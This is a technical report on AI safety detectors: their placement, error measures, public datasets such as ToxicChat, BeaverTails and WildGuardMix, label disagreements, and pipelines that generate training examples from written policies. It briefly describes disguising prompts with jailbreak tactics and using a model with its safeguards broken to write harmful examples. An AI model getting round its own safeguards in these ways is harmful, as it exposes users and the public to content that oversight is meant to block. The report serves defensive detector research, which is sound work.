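# Public and Synthetic Data for Training and Testing AI Safety Detectors

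## What a safety detector does and what standard it enforces

A safety detector is a model that reads a prompt to a language model, or the language model's answer, and decides whether a written safety policy forbids it. Engineers also call it a guardrail model, guard model or safety classifier. It is separate from the language model, so a company can retrain or replace one without changing the other. Most detectors learn from texts that a person or another language model has labelled as allowed or forbidden. Some of these texts come from published datasets, and a language model generates others on request. Labels from either source may not match the company's policy.

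### Where a detector sits and what it returns

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper about a safety detector, divides the detector's work into two tasks. In prompt moderation, the detector judges whether the user's request is unsafe. In response moderation, it judges whether the answer is unsafe, given the request.

A detector that handles prompts can block a request before the language model generates any text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open detector from Astroware AI that works only at this stage. With no answer to examine, it has to infer intent from the wording of the request. A detector that runs after the model has more information because it can examine the answer, and the same question about a drug can get a careful answer or a reckless one.

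Some detectors evaluate a prompt and its answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company replaced separate input and output detectors with a single detector of this kind because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request. The change increased compute use by 50%. Anthropic then offset the increase by screening all traffic with a small probe, which reads the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes text and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger detector. The finished system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar sequence for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast detectors pick out all content in the domain and a slower reasoning model reviews it.

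Agents, which are language models that can also run code or operate other software, need more than the screening of prompts and answers. *guardscope* (2026) also lists checks on the agent's actions and on the code it writes.

A detector's output can be a single digit, 0 for allowed and 1 for forbidden. Many detectors add a category and a confidence score. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a detector from Alibaba whose first generated token is the category. The probability of that token serves as the confidence score, and the detector then writes an explanation only if the operator wants one. The operator also sets a threshold for each category, and the verdict is "unsafe" only when the confidence reaches it. Lowering a threshold catches more forbidden text but also flags more allowed text.

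The application that uses a detector determines what happens after a request is flagged. It may block the request, log it, or send it to a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, a less capable model answers it instead.

### Why a list of categories is not a policy

A taxonomy is a list of harm categories. The categories name topics, and on most topics, such as medicines, people ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones. The Alibaba detector comes with 28 categories, including "Medicine", which is described as offering diagnoses, treatment plans or prescriptions without professional qualifications. Operators can override that description with a rule in ordinary language, and *YuFeng-XGuard* gives two sample rules that touch on medicines. One narrows the category to text that encourages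 readers to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels and classes everything else as safe. The other, a rule on restricted goods that an online shop might adopt, covers any request for medical goods, including pharmaceuticals.

On a plain reading, the three standards sort the same texts like this:

| Text | Built-in description | Unofficial sales only | Restricted goods |
|---|---|---|---|
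| A question about what ibuprofen does | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An answer telling a user to start a blood pressure drug | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A customer's request to order aspirin | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An advertisement for prescription sleeping pills from an unlicensed seller | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |

All four texts are about medicines, but no one could infer any of the three rules from that topic alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* states the general point: "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary." Even the written rules leave gaps. For example, a ban on "requests" for pharmaceuticals does not settle whether an advertisement is banned, because an advertisement offers goods rather than requesting them.

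A policy has to supply that boundary. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy include an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for both violating and permitted content, and short borderline examples. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, propose a format that lists what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. They give two example policies for the same risk, alcohol. Where adults may drink, the assistant must not explain how a minor could get beer, but it may state the legal drinking age. Where the law bans alcohol, it must give no information about alcoholic drinks but may suggest alternatives.

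*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), which grades chatbots' answers to patients, shows how fine the line between severity levels can be. Its rubric rates "take an antihistamine" at severity 2 and an instruction to start a blood pressure medication, with no doctor's confirmation, at severity 3. "You should take a higher dose of your medication" is rated 2 or 3 depending on whether the medication needs a prescription, which the sentence alone does not reveal.

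Rules can also interact: an exception can waive a rule that a conversation would otherwise break, and a condition can turn an acceptable conversation into a violation, so the topic alone is not enough to judge a conversation. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten general language models and five detectors could apply such rules when given them in writing. The best of them, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when exceptions and conditions applied.

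A detector trained on labelled examples "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI puts it. It infers a boundary from what the forbidden examples have in common and how they differ from the allowed ones, so it enforces the standard of whoever assigned the labels. A policy-conditioned detector, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, avoids this problem because it is given the policy at the time of use. Labelled data is still useful, though. OpenAI also found that detectors trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and they are cheaper and faster to run.

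### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an allowed text that it flags, and a false negative is a forbidden text that it lets through. Four measures summarise them:

- Recall is the share of forbidden texts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of allowed texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact forbidden.
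- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of forbidden and allowed text in the traffic, whereas recall and the false positive rate do not, because each describes only one class of text. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate reads 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1% are forbidden.

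| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Allowed | 39,600 | 950,400 | 990,000 |
| Total | 48,600 | 951,400 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 ÷ 48,600, or 18.5%. More than four in five flags are wrong, because 4% of the many harmless prompts is a larger number than 90% of the few harmful ones. F1 is 0.31. On a test set with equal numbers of forbidden and allowed prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 95.7% and an F1 of 0.93.

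These error rates are realistic. Averaged over seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard model has a false positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. Its average F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) was the best among the open detectors compared. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured almost the same rates in a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. On 237 English messages about social engineering (attempts to manipulate someone into giving up money or access), the service had 92.5% recall and a 4.3% false positive rate. Roughly half of those messages were harmful, and precision was 95.7%. If only 1% were harmful, precision would be about 18%, with a cautious lower bound of 8.3% that Tuzhykov calculated to allow for the small sample.

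The 1% share of forbidden prompts is an assumption, and the example detector's precision depends heavily on it. Precision would be about 2% if 0.1% of prompts were forbidden, and about 71% if 10% were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that operators rarely know the true rate precisely and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. It adds that testers often choose deliberately difficult harmless cases, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic may be lower than the one they measured. The rate of violations also varies between topics, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate means something different in a rare category than in a common one.

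The surest way to raise precision is to cut the false positive rate. At 90% recall and 1% forbidden prompts, that rate has to fall to about 0.9% before half the flags are right. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that deployed detectors often need a rate below 1%. It also reports that one safety detector, held to a 1% false positive rate, caught only 40.0% of unsafe text, and only 13.8% when it reasoned in writing before answering. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's two-stage system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, the 990,000 allowed prompts in the example would produce 495 false flags instead of 39,600. However, the system covers a much narrower range of content than a general detector does, chiefly weapons capable of mass harm.

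How many false positives are acceptable depends on how much harm a miss would do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It acknowledges that this choice hurt people with everyday health questions, such as how to read a lab result. For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time in cybersecurity, and expected it to block some harmless requests.

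### Why labelled examples are scarce

The low rate of violations also makes training data hard to collect. If one prompt in a hundred breaks the policy, a reviewer has to read about 100,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 1,000 violations. If the policy has thirty rules, the training data must include examples for each, and some rules concern things that almost nobody asks about.

Many of the most useful texts are private. Real reports of fraud or abuse contain personal details, and a company may have no right to pass them to labellers, let alone publish them. Every message in Tuzhykov's test set is synthetic, which the sponsor said it wanted partly to protect real children's data. Labelling is also expensive. OpenAI describes curating thousands of examples by hand for a conventional detector and retraining it when the policy changes. Labellers have to know the policy well to label borderline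 examples, which are the ones a detector most needs.

Labelled examples are scarcest for a new policy, since nobody has yet labelled anything under it. Public data may not fill the gap. Baracaldo and colleagues found few datasets for something as ordinary as a company's rules on discussing its competitors, and one open dataset that covered child safety had fewer than ten examples of it. They add that publishers of open datasets often leave it unclear which guidelines they followed. A developer with a new policy can borrow examples labelled under another standard or have a language model write new ones.

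### Three meanings of drift

Practitioners who complain that training data has drifted from the safety standard may have any of three problems in mind.

A *policy mismatch* occurs when an example's label differs from the one the policy requires. If a company permits general questions about dosage but a dataset marks them as forbidden, training on those examples pushes the detector towards a rule the company never adopted.

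A *distribution gap* is a difference between the examples in a dataset and the traffic the detector receives in use. It can cause errors even when every label is correct, for instance if the training questions about medicines are long and tidy but the real ones are short, misspelled and half in another language.

An *outdated label* agrees with an earlier version of the policy but not with the current one, because nobody relabeled the example after the company changed the policy.

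## What public datasets supply and why their labels disagree

A developer with a new policy can begin with public datasets, which are cheap and already labeled. Even companies with plenty of private data use them. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists the training data behind fourteen detectors. Eleven were trained on their makers' in-house data, and six of those were also trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations that Anthropic published.

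### Where the texts and labels come from

Of the six datasets that recur throughout the research on detectors, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to ordinary use. It samples the first messages that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023. Four researchers labelled the prompts toxic or non-toxic. Because few were toxic, the team used Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, to label the lowest-scoring ones non-toxic. A trial suggested that this would miss one toxic prompt in 48. In the finished dataset, 7.1% of the prompts are toxic.

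Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, built the OpenAI Moderation dataset from texts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and texts from a language model. The labels follow a taxonomy of sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content. The taxonomy also lists allowed content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) reused 1,679 of these texts in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*.

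BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 both combine provocative prompts with answers from models that often comply. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers) and one other collection, and had the model Alpaca-7B answer them. Crowdworkers then checked each question-answer pair as a unit against 14 harm categories. The headline figure of 333,963 labelled pairs is the number of judgements they made on 99,734 different pairs, an average of 3.3 per pair.

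*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, takes its prompts from four collections, one of them again Anthropic's. Mistral-7B wrote most of the answers, but it complied with so many harmful requests that a second model wrote 5,200 refusals. At least three annotators judged each conversation as a whole. When they found it unsafe, three language models voted on whether the answer itself was harmful.

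Language models wrote most of WildGuardMix. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated plain harmful requests in 13 categories, along with harmless prompts that resemble them. They disguised both with jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) taken from real conversations. For many prompts, they had models write one answer that complied and one that refused.

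*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a small, handwritten dataset for testing whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by a small edit. A safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), while its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Researchers call prompts that look alike but differ in intent paired examples.

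| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the text | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166 prompts | Chatbot users | Four researchers, after an automatic filter |
| OpenAI Moderation | At least 1,679 texts | Web authors and a language model | People, using OpenAI's taxonomy |
| BeaverTails | 99,734 question-answer pairs | People (questions) and Alpaca-7B (answers) | More than 70 crowdworkers |
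| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 prompts and conversations | Mostly people (prompts) and models (answers) | 12 annotators, plus three models for some answers |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 training items and 5,299 test items | Mostly models | Mostly models (training), three people per item (test) |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Researchers | The same researchers, by design |

A dataset can be both public and synthetic, because "public" describes who can obtain it and "synthetic" describes how it was made. For example, about 87% of WildGuardMix's training data is generated, while 11% is prompts that annotators wrote for earlier datasets and only 2% is prompts from real users.

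Labels can also be synthetic. GPT-4 checked the labels on WildGuardMix's generated answers, and in a sample of 500 items it matched the annotators' majority on 92% of prompts but only 82% of answers. For the prompts from real users, Rao and colleagues relied on OpenAI's moderation service, which caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts when Lin and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat. If the 944 user prompts that WildGuardMix labels benign are a random draw from similar traffic, around 6% of them would count as toxic under ToxicChat's rule.

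### One exchange, several labels

Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine and the assistant refuses. On a plain reading of the labelling rules, four of the datasets would record this exchange as follows:

| Dataset | What gets a label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | The question and answer together | Safe |
| Aegis 2.0 | The prompt and the answer | Prompt unsafe, answer safe |
| WildGuardMix | The prompt, the answer, and whether the answer refuses | Prompt harmful, answer harmless, refusal |
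| OpenAI Moderation | A single text | No violation, because the taxonomy has no category for drugs |

None of these labels is a mistake. Ji and colleagues labeled exchanges by whether any risk remains after the response, so a harmful question followed by a good refusal counts as safe. Their label works for a detector that reads whole exchanges. A developer who applied it to the question alone would train a prompt detector to treat a request for a methamphetamine recipe as safe because Alpaca-7B refused it.

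Aegis 2.0 can produce the opposite error. Ghosh and colleagues label each prompt with the annotators' verdict on the whole conversation, reasoning that a prompt which draws out a harmful answer should count as unsafe. That makes sense for a disguised attack, but a harmless question could also be labeled unsafe if Mistral-7B gave it a harmful answer.

Annotators also disagree when they apply the same rule. Agreement on the safety label was about 82% in BeaverTails and 74% in Aegis 2.0. For the WildGuardMix test set, Rao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers, which is moderate agreement. Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was higher in ToxicChat, at 96%, but two labellers who each marked a random 7% of prompts as toxic would agree on about 87% of them.

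These differences affect detectors' scores. The WildGuard detector, which Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, has an F1 of 89.4 (out of 100) on prompts from the first version of Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that WildGuard suits the Aegis labels but flags too much by OpenAI's, and that datasets disagree more about prompts than about answers. The team suspects that some dataset makers let a borderline prompt through because they trust the model to answer it safely, whereas others want to stop it before it reaches the model. A company has to make the same choice, and it can't tell from a dataset's label which option the makers chose.

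### What public data is good for and what it lacks

Public data can give a detector experience of how people actually write. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Rao and colleagues removed one source at a time from WildGuardMix and retrained their detector. The scores are F1:

| Source removed | Prompts, public tests | Prompts, WildGuardMix test | Answers, public tests | Answers, WildGuardMix test |
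|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Generated jailbreaks | 84.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| Generated plain requests | 83.6 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
| Real users' prompts | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| Prompts annotators wrote | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |

Removing any one source lowers the averages on public tests, and Rao and colleagues conclude that each source is essential. Their own test set supports this less well, because some scores there rise slightly when a source is missing. Removing the 1,888 prompts from real users lowers the detector's F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, the test that consists of real text. ToxicChat is one of five tests in the public average for prompts, so its drop accounts for 2.1 of the 2.2 points that the average loses.

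Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with older data. They trained the same small language model separately on each of six earlier toxicity datasets. The best of these detectors reached an F1 of 51.6 on ToxicChat, while training on ToxicChat itself gave 72.1. Pooling all six older datasets gave only 42.7, lower than either of the best two alone. Developers who generate their own examples can also use real prompts as models of style.

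Public tests also let developers compare detectors on the same prompts, as the Qwen team did with its own detector and seven others, although mislabelled items or overlap with training data can distort such rankings. Public data can also save a lot of money without much loss of quality. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Aegis 2.0, and it outperformed Llama Guard 3, which Meta had built from the same base model with private data.

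The gaps are largest where violations are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. Public datasets can also have few examples of rare violations. Ghosh and colleagues found that WildGuardMix covers child sexual abuse and suicide poorly. Examples covering an organisation's own rules, such as those on discussing competitors, are even rarer.

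Licences also limit which datasets developers can use. Ghosh and colleagues argue that three of them are unsuitable for training commercial detectors because their text came from OpenAI models or from models trained on OpenAI output. GPT-4 wrote most of WildGuardMix. The Alpaca model that answered BeaverTails' questions was trained on the output of OpenAI models, and Vicuna, which supplied ToxicChat's answers, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Their employer, NVIDIA, was promoting its own dataset as the commercial alternative, so a developer should check the current terms. NVIDIA did follow its own reading of the licences, though, and assembled a new group of models to label answers instead of using WildGuard.

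Markov and colleagues advise developers to "use public datasets with care". Detectors they trained on public data did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer. They recommend using public data to build a rough first version of a detector, but warn that it can make the detector worse once developers have enough properly labelled examples from real use.

### Relabelling old examples to one standard

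One way to handle conflicting labels is to discard them and label the texts again, as Mo and colleagues did for GuardZoo. The dataset combines 32,460 conversations and prompts from nine earlier datasets. Aegis 2.0 supplied the most (9,219), followed by WildGuardMix, ToxicChat, BeaverTails and S-Eval. OpenAI Moderation and three datasets about agents supplied the rest. The team matched up the old categories and merged those that often occurred together, which left 15.

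Three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) then classified every example as safe or unsafe and identified which of the 15 categories each unsafe example violated. The team accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 examples, and human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327 (38%).

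The models never voted on the old labels, so the 38% does not measure how often the nine datasets contradicted one another. It also includes texts that all three models labeled unsafe but put in different categories. Such splits can easily arise, because 35% of the unsafe examples in GuardZoo belong to more than one category. Mo and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, but 62% of the labels came from models alone. If all three models mislabeled, say, medical questions in the same way, no annotator would have seen the affected examples.

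Some categories remained rare after merging. Only 70 examples concern child abuse alone, compared with 2,259 for hate speech, discrimination and harassment.

GuardZoo's single standard made it possible to test whether detectors cope with unfamiliar text. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several detectors on seven of the sources and kept back ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. They also tested RouteGuard, their own system, which passes each text to specialised detectors. The table gives F1 on unsafe content:

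| Detector | New examples from familiar sources | Held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.26 | 36.94 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.38 | 46.43 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.46 | 66.11 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.88 | 65.64 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 66.33 |

Qwen3Guard-8B's score falls from 91.26 to 36.94, which looks like the result of a distribution gap. Conflicting labels are an unlikely cause, because all nine sources had been relabelled using the same procedure.

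However, accuracy fell much less than F1, from 88.99% to 81.45%. Accuracy reflects how many errors a detector made, while F1 also depends on how many of its flags were right. The published scores imply that unsafe content makes up nearly 60% of the familiar test and roughly 15% to 22% of the held-out one. Even with unchanged error rates, that difference alone would have lowered Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 to between 61 and 69 on the held-out sources.

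About half of its fall comes from the change in mix. The other half comes from a drop in recall, from about 97% to between 25% and 35%. The results for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were close to what the change in mix alone would produce, which suggests that they handled the new texts fairly well.

Fine-tuning may even have damaged Qwen3Guard-8B. Before Mo and colleagues trained it further, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gave it an F1 of between 69 and 83 on prompts from the same two held-out sources. Those scores use the original labels, so they are only roughly comparable with the later ones, but a developer who fine-tunes an existing detector would be wise to test it on unrelated sources before and after.

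A smaller relabelling project shows how much a new standard can change labels. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a detector that the company FutureAGI built for businesses. The team combined public datasets, including ToxicChat, with some private data. After reading samples, they concluded that many labels were based on keywords without regard to context. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro reconsider each example and explain its decision, and they checked samples of the proposed changes themselves.

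The process changed 20.9% of 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from violation to compliant and 341 the other way. Avinash and colleagues read this as correcting many false positives. It could equally mean that Gemini applies a more permissive standard than the original labellers did, and the counts cannot show which explanation is right. Gemini's proposed changes would also have cleared 2,104 images labelled as violations, but the team kept all of those labels to avoid losing any unsafe examples.

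### A third label for disputed content

Relabelling forces every text into one of two classes. The Qwen team instead added a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful in some contexts or under some policies but not others. An operator can treat this content as forbidden (strict mode) or as allowed (loose mode). Aegis 2.0 had a similar label, "Needs Caution", which annotators could choose when they were unsure. The Qwen team had few examples that people had marked as controversial, so it used detectors to find more.

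The method relies on the fact that a detector's strictness depends on its training mix. In early experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made a detector more permissive, so that it began to clear borderline texts it had previously flagged. The team used this effect as follows:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained one strict detector and one loose detector by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
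3. Both detectors labelled the second half, and texts on which they disagreed became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that every example got a new label from detectors that had not trained on it.
5. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped to correct remaining errors in the labels.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about the second step. It describes the strict detector as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts the early experiments.

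The third label makes a large difference on some tests. These are F1 scores on prompts for the 4-billion-parameter version, before the final correction step:

| Test | Two labels only | Third label, strict mode | Third label, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis, first version | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
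| WildGuardMix | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Loose mode raises the detector's score by about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and lowers it by about as much on the first version of Aegis. The same detector can look mediocre or excellent depending on how well its treatment of borderline prompts matches the labels, which is strong evidence that the datasets use different thresholds for labeling a prompt unsafe.

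The ranking also depends on how the mode is chosen. For its headline averages, the Qwen team uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scores better on each test, which gives the 8-billion-parameter version 90.0 on English prompts. The same version averages 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, both slightly below the best competing detector's 87.0. Choosing the mode by test is reasonable if an operator knows which one fits its policy, but a company with a new policy would need its own labelled examples to find out.

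The "Controversial" label marks texts on which two detectors trained on different mixes of data disagreed. Sensible policies will differ on some of these texts, and others will just be hard to classify. An operator can set the whole group to count as safe or unsafe, but cannot use that setting to allow questions about drug doses while forbidding questions about weapons.

### Datasets built from official policies

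Researchers can also start with written rules and create examples to fit them. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 official documents, such as platforms' conduct rules, the EU AI Act and guidance from bar associations. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. They then had models with few safeguards write texts that each break a particular rule, and used a second prompt to turn each text into an allowed counterpart on the same topic. The dataset contains over 100,000 examples across eight domains, including finance, law, education and human resources.

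Two different works are named PolyGuard. Kang's is a dataset for testing detectors against official rules. Kumar and colleagues' PolyGuard, published in 2025, is a multilingual detector with accompanying datasets. *TRACE* lists the detector's training set at 1.91 million samples, and it is the competitor that averaged 87.0 in the Qwen team's comparison.

Kang and colleagues ran 19 detectors on their dataset and found that performance varied widely between rules. On examples based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across the social media examples, precision averaged 0.701 and recall 0.479, so the detectors missed more than half of the violations on average.

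They interpret the low recall as a conservative bias, in which detectors let violations pass to avoid false alarms, but the numbers fit that explanation poorly. Half of the test examples are allowed, so a detector with average precision and recall would wrongly flag about 20% of the allowed examples, which is a lot for a detector that supposedly avoids false alarms.

A simpler explanation is that many detectors had never learned the rules in question. OpenAI's text moderation service caught none of the finance or law violations, which is unsurprising if its categories are still close to the sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content that Markov and colleagues described. IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian caught 86% of the finance violations and 74% of the law violations. Newer versions of a detector can also improve on some rules and get worse on others. Between the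 first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but F1 on hate speech peaked with the third version and then fell slightly.

Official documents make the standard explicit, so a developer can look up the rule behind an example and decide whether to adopt it. The example's label can still be wrong if the model that wrote the example did not follow its instructions. Most of the documents come from Western institutions and global platforms, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that risks specific to other regions are missing.

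## Generating examples from a written policy

The makers of a public dataset usually collect texts first and label them afterwards. A developer generating examples from a policy instead starts with a label, such as "breaks the rule on helping minors buy alcohol", and asks a language model to write a text that fits it. The developer can then get a thousand examples of a violation that real users rarely commit. But the model may not have followed the request, so the label may be wrong. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, who built a small detector at Apple, treat every label as weak until they have cleaned the data (*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, 2025).

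Published methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Write the policy, including what it allows.
2. Divide it into narrow cases.
3. Prompt a generator for forbidden and allowed examples of each case.
4. Vary the wording, style and language.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Check that each example still deserves its label.

### Writing and dividing the policy

IBM's Granite.Trust Policy Tools, released in August 2026, make a good worked example because the code and the sample policies are public. Each policy is a text file that covers a group of related risks. For each risk, the file has a short description, a type of reply (such as an explicit refusal or a polite redirection) and two lists in ordinary language, `reply_cannot_contain` and `reply_may_contain`. In this format, the two alcohol policies of Baracaldo and colleagues look like this, slightly shortened:

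| | Where adults may drink | Where alcohol is banned |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Requests from or about minors getting or drinking beer | Any request related to drinking alcohol |
| `reply_cannot_contain` | How minors can get alcohol; ways around age checks; encouragement to drink | Any information about alcoholic drinks; bars and shops; recipes with alcohol |
| `reply_may_contain` | The legal drinking age; effects of alcohol on developing bodies; a polite refusal | A polite explanation that the topic is unavailable; non-alcoholic alternatives |

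Suppose a 17-year-old tourist asks a travel assistant how old people have to be to drink beer. The assistant may give the age in a country where adults may drink, but it has to change the subject, perhaps to a juice bar, in a country where alcohol is banned. An answer that gives the age would therefore be an allowed example in the first country's training data and a forbidden example in the second's.

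The tourist's question also shows a gap in the format. Both lists describe replies, so a developer can use them to label answers but not always to label prompts. The policy for places where adults may drink covers the question and sets "explicit refusal" as the reply type, yet it permits a reply that answers the question. The file can therefore be read either way on whether a prompt detector should flag the question. Adding lists of forbidden and allowed prompts would help a developer who wants to build a prompt detector.

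IBM tested the format with people who work in AI safety and regulation. Baracaldo and colleagues drafted 102 policies from published benchmarks, risk frameworks and other companies' rules. Five participants, including legal and cybersecurity experts, debated and edited them. A sixth, who had real authority in the organisation, then approved or rejected the results as if IBM were about to deploy them. Participants merged duplicates and regrouped risks, and the approver rejected some policies because the risk did not seem to need one, which left 80 policies.

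This kind of editing matters for training data because two overlapping policies with different rules can give the same text conflicting labels. The trial prompted the team to build a tool that looks for cases where one policy allows what another forbids.

In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote one new policy from scratch. They found the format easy to follow, although they copied the file into Word to edit it. The two trials had nine participants in total, and neither compared the format with an ordinary written policy. The trials are evidence that lawyers can use the format, but they did not test whether a more carefully edited policy produces a better detector.

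The developer has to break the policy into cases narrow enough for a single request to the generator. A generator asked for "alcohol violations" is likely to return many versions of the most obvious one, such as a teenager trying to buy beer without identification, and may never produce one in which a parent asks how much wine to give a child. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for text and images, splits its policy into fine-grained categories and extracts keywords for each. It also combines several rules to create examples that break more than one of them. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training detectors on custom policies, reports that dividing the policy in this way was essential to the quality of its data.

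### From the policy to a finished example

IBM's pipeline takes one risk from a policy file, together with some sample questions, and repeats five stages until it has enough examples:

1. **Write prompts.** A template turns the policy into instructions for the generator, which writes questions intended to draw out a forbidden reply. Each round includes a new random selection of the sample questions, to keep the results varied.
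2. **Remove duplicates.** The pipeline compares each new prompt with the samples and with earlier prompts, using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording.
3. **Filter the prompts.** Granite Guardian, IBM's own detector, judges each prompt by the policy. Only prompts that it rates unsafe go forward.
4. **Write replies.** The generator writes a safe reply to each remaining prompt, guided by `reply_may_contain`.
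5. **Filter the replies.** Granite Guardian checks the replies, and only those that it rates safe stay in the dataset.

Under the ban on alcohol, stage 1 might produce a request for a good bar near the beach, and stage 4 might produce a reply that politely changes the subject to fruit juice.

Stage 3 includes a filter because generators often produce harmless questions when a developer asks for harmful ones. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that training on those questions with their "forbidden" label would lead to over-refusal. However, the filter also discards any forbidden prompt that Granite Guardian fails to recognise, so the new detector is not trained on the cases that were hardest for the old one.

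The finished dataset consists of forbidden prompts with safe replies. That suits a chatbot that has to learn how to decline, and IBM used the data to fine-tune language models in this way. A detector needs examples of both classes, and the pairs provide only half of what it needs:

| Type of detector | What the pairs supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detector | Forbidden prompts | Allowed prompts |
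| Response detector | Allowed replies | Forbidden replies |

Some of the missing prompts can be recovered from the questions that stage 3 removed. The team noticed that some of these were harmless, though their wording resembled a violation. They could be the most valuable allowed examples for a detector, once someone has checked Granite Guardian's judgments of them. Producing the missing replies requires a generator that complies with forbidden requests. In the *SingGuard* pipeline, a model with its safeguards broken writes the harmful prompts and answers, while a normally trained model writes refusals, helpful answers that stay within the policy, and harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. The helpful answers are important because a response detector whose only allowed examples were refusals might learn to flag everything else.

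IBM's pairs are also useful for testing. Developers can use the prompts to measure a prompt detector's recall, and the replies to measure how often a response detector flags a safe answer.

### Varying the form without changing the label

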